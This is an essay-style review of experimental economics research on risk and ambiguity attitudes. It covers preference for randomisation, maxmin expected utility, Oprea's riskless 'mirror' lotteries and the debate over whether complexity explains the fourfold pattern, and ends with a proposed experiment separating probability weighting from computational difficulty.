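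Under some of these rules, an agent may prefer a coin toss between two options to either option alone. Many people do randomise when experimenters let them, but these rules often don't explain why. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen studied questions in which one option dominated the other, so any mixture of the two was worse than the better option. Around 40% of participants still mixed, even after a change of procedure had cut the share by more than 20 percentage points. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, compared a strict preference for mixtures with two other explanations, noise and uncertainty about one's own preferences. Fewer than 15% of observations fitted a strict preference for mixtures.

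### Bets on unknown odds

Maxmin expected utility, the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule, explains the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem, but it also predicts that people avoid unknown odds in other cases. Suppose an urn holds balls of ten colours in unknown proportions, and an agent treats the colours alike. The lowest probability she considers for any one colour is then at most 10%, so she never prefers a bet on one colour to a known 10% chance of the same prize.

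Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2018) tested more than 500 people with gains and losses of varying likelihood. People showed the usual aversion to unknown odds when gains were moderately likely. When gains were unlikely or losses were possible, they were indifferent to unknown odds or even sought them out. A rule that always assumes the worst odds a person considers possible can't describe this reversal, which resembles the fourfold pattern for known risks.

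Ahn, Choi and co-authors (2014) tested the rule's shape by having participants divide money among three assets, each of which paid in a different state. Participants knew the probability of only one state. Maxmin expected utility has kinked indifference curves, which imply that an agent should hold equal amounts of the assets that pay in the other two states over a range of prices. For a majority of participants, the data did not reject ordinary expected utility with a single belief. The rest varied a good deal, and some liked unknown odds.

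Yoram Halevy (2007) found that participants who priced a two-stage lottery with known probabilities the same as the equivalent one-stage lottery were mostly indifferent between known and unknown odds. Those who avoided unknown odds tended to misprice the two-stage lottery. Some of what looks like distrust of one's probabilities may therefore be difficulty combining them, an explanation that doesn't involve sets of beliefs.

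### Gambles with the risk removed

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked whether difficulty in computing a value could also explain the fourfold pattern and loss aversion. Participants priced sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 boxes holding $25 and 10 holding nothing. The lottery version would pay the contents of one box opened at random, while the "mirror" version would pay the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 in this example. A mirror involves no risk, so pricing it at anything but the average is a mistake.

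Participants priced the mirror too high when 10 boxes held $25 and too low when 90 did, and the errors reversed for losses, which is the fourfold pattern seen with lotteries. The main run had 184 online participants, a fifth of whom were paid according to one of their choices. On average, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, and the counterpart of loss aversion was 80% as strong. Participants who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to price lotteries further from their mean, with a correlation of 0.62. If an attitude to risk caused these patterns, participants should show them with lotteries but not with mirrors, and only 14% did. Across the experiments, changing how participants were asked for a price changed their answers about four times as much as removing the risk did.

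In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) attributed Oprea's results to a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the remaining quarter, the median price of a mirror was about equal to its average, while the median prices of lotteries followed prospect theory. Simonsohn added in Data Colada that careless answers can look like the fourfold pattern. Someone who picks a price at random between $0 and $25 will usually overprice a 10% chance of $25 and underprice a 90% chance. Of Oprea's participants, 21% gave incoherent prices, compared with 3% in earlier studies.

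Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to train participants, whose error rates fell sharply as they received corrections. Even among those who made no errors, the mean prices of mirrors departed from the averages in the direction prospect theory predicts for lotteries, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained.

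The two analyses are compatible. Many careful participants priced mirrors correctly, and the others erred mostly in one direction. But random prices would err in that direction too, so the skew alone does not show that participants misjudged value in the same way. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, accepts that random answers could produce this skew and says that mirrors were designed to measure such behaviour. If so, the mirrors measure the amount of carelessness in this experiment, and the 21% suggests that participants were more careless than in earlier experiments.

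Asking people to choose instead of naming a price avoids part of the problem, because random choices push the result towards an even split. George Wu, one of Banki's co-authors, ran such a test. Data Colada reports that participants took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries but not with mirrors. Only about half took the 10% lottery, so the taste for long shots was weaker than it appears when people name prices. According to Oprea, Ferdinand Vieider had earlier found that people made almost identical choices for lotteries and mirrors.

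### When participants know there is no risk

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran much larger tests, with more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. In the basic task, participants chose between a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and a sure sum $1 above or below the gamble's mean. Someone who maximises the mean would take the sure sum half the time. In the riskless counterpart, participants chose between the same sure sum and a bag in which every ticket paid the same amount, shown as the formula p × $30.

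| Version | Sure sum chosen over gamble | Same sum chosen over riskless bag |
|---|---|---|
| Participants choose first, describe payoffs later | 76% | 64% |
| Participants describe payoffs before choosing | 74% | 55% |
| Display modelled on Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| The same display, with reminders that there is no risk | 76% | 53% |

With real gambles, participants were about equally cautious in every version. With riskless bags, the apparent caution almost disappeared once the experimenters stressed that there was no risk. The participants' own descriptions suggest that some had mistaken the riskless bags for risky ones. They took the sure sum 71% of the time when they described a riskless bag as uncertain, and 53% of the time when they did not.

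The riskless tasks remained hard even with the reminders, and participants chose the smaller amount 27% of the time, but their mistakes no longer favoured one side much. Difficulty therefore produced errors without the pattern, which is strong evidence that it was not the main cause of caution here. The evidence bears less directly on Oprea's results, because Bernheim and colleagues studied caution over small gains and Allais-type reversals, and did not test loss aversion or ask for prices.

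The survey in *When Are Decisions Improvable?* also asked participants how confident they were in each choice. The paper argues that low confidence is a poor sign of a mistake, because it often reflects only the chance that a gamble will turn out badly. Enke and Graeber (2026) repeated and amended the survey in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, because people who really were unsure which choice was best could also have given such answers.

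### Mistakes and preferences

Oprea concludes that the anomalies are weak evidence of people's real tastes for risk, and that policy should not accommodate these anomalies. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, replies that Kahneman and Tversky never thought the patterns were rational or specific to risk, and that they based prospect theory on general features of perception, such as the way people judge brightness or temperature against what they are used to. On this reading, finding the patterns in riskless tasks supports the theory. Oprea agrees that the patterns are real and that prospect theory describes them, so the two disagree mostly about what causes them.

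The cause matters for advice, but knowing it would not settle which rule is rational. An experiment can show that someone mispriced a mirror, because a mirror has a correct price, but no price for a lottery is correct for everyone. A person who values a 90% chance of $25 at $19 may have misjudged it, or may dislike the 10% chance of nothing. As Bernheim and colleagues argue, evidence can show that someone misunderstood her options or their consequences, but it is unclear what evidence could show that a person who understood them perfectly should have had a different objective. The same limit applies to every study of which formula fits people's choices. Even if half of all people maximised a quantile, that would not be a reason to ignore losses beyond it.

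### Separating distorted weights from hard sums

An experiment would have to vary risk and difficulty separately for the same people to distinguish distorted weighting from difficulty in computing a value. Participants could choose between a sure sum and 100 boxes, 90 of which hold $25. If they chose the boxes, they would receive the contents of one random box in some trials and the average of all the boxes in others. The experimenter could make either version harder by dividing the 90 boxes into a dozen groups with different labels, without changing any payoff or probability. Before each choice, participants would state what each option could pay, so the experimenter could exclude anyone who mistook a certain payment for a risky one.

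If people distort probabilities because of their attitude to risk, the fourfold pattern should appear in the version with one random box but not in the version with the average, and it should stay the same however many groups there are. If difficulty is the cause, the pattern should appear in both versions and grow with the number of groups. If the pattern grows with the number of groups only in the random-box version, which involves risk, then difficulty would be changing how people weigh risks, and neither explanation would be enough alone.

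Bernheim and colleagues have carried out much of the riskless half of this design, and Bernheim and Sprenger's split gambles are a first step towards the other half. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, a theoretical paper from November 2026, offers a way to separate the value of a lottery's prizes from the effect of its probability tree. This method could help measure the results.

Another useful test would be to make lotteries easier to value, but Oprea points out that it is hard to verify that a lottery has become easier. Printing the mean beside each option would remove the arithmetic, though it might also suggest to participants that they ought to maximise the mean. A shift towards the mean would then be weak evidence of how they had weighed the probabilities before.
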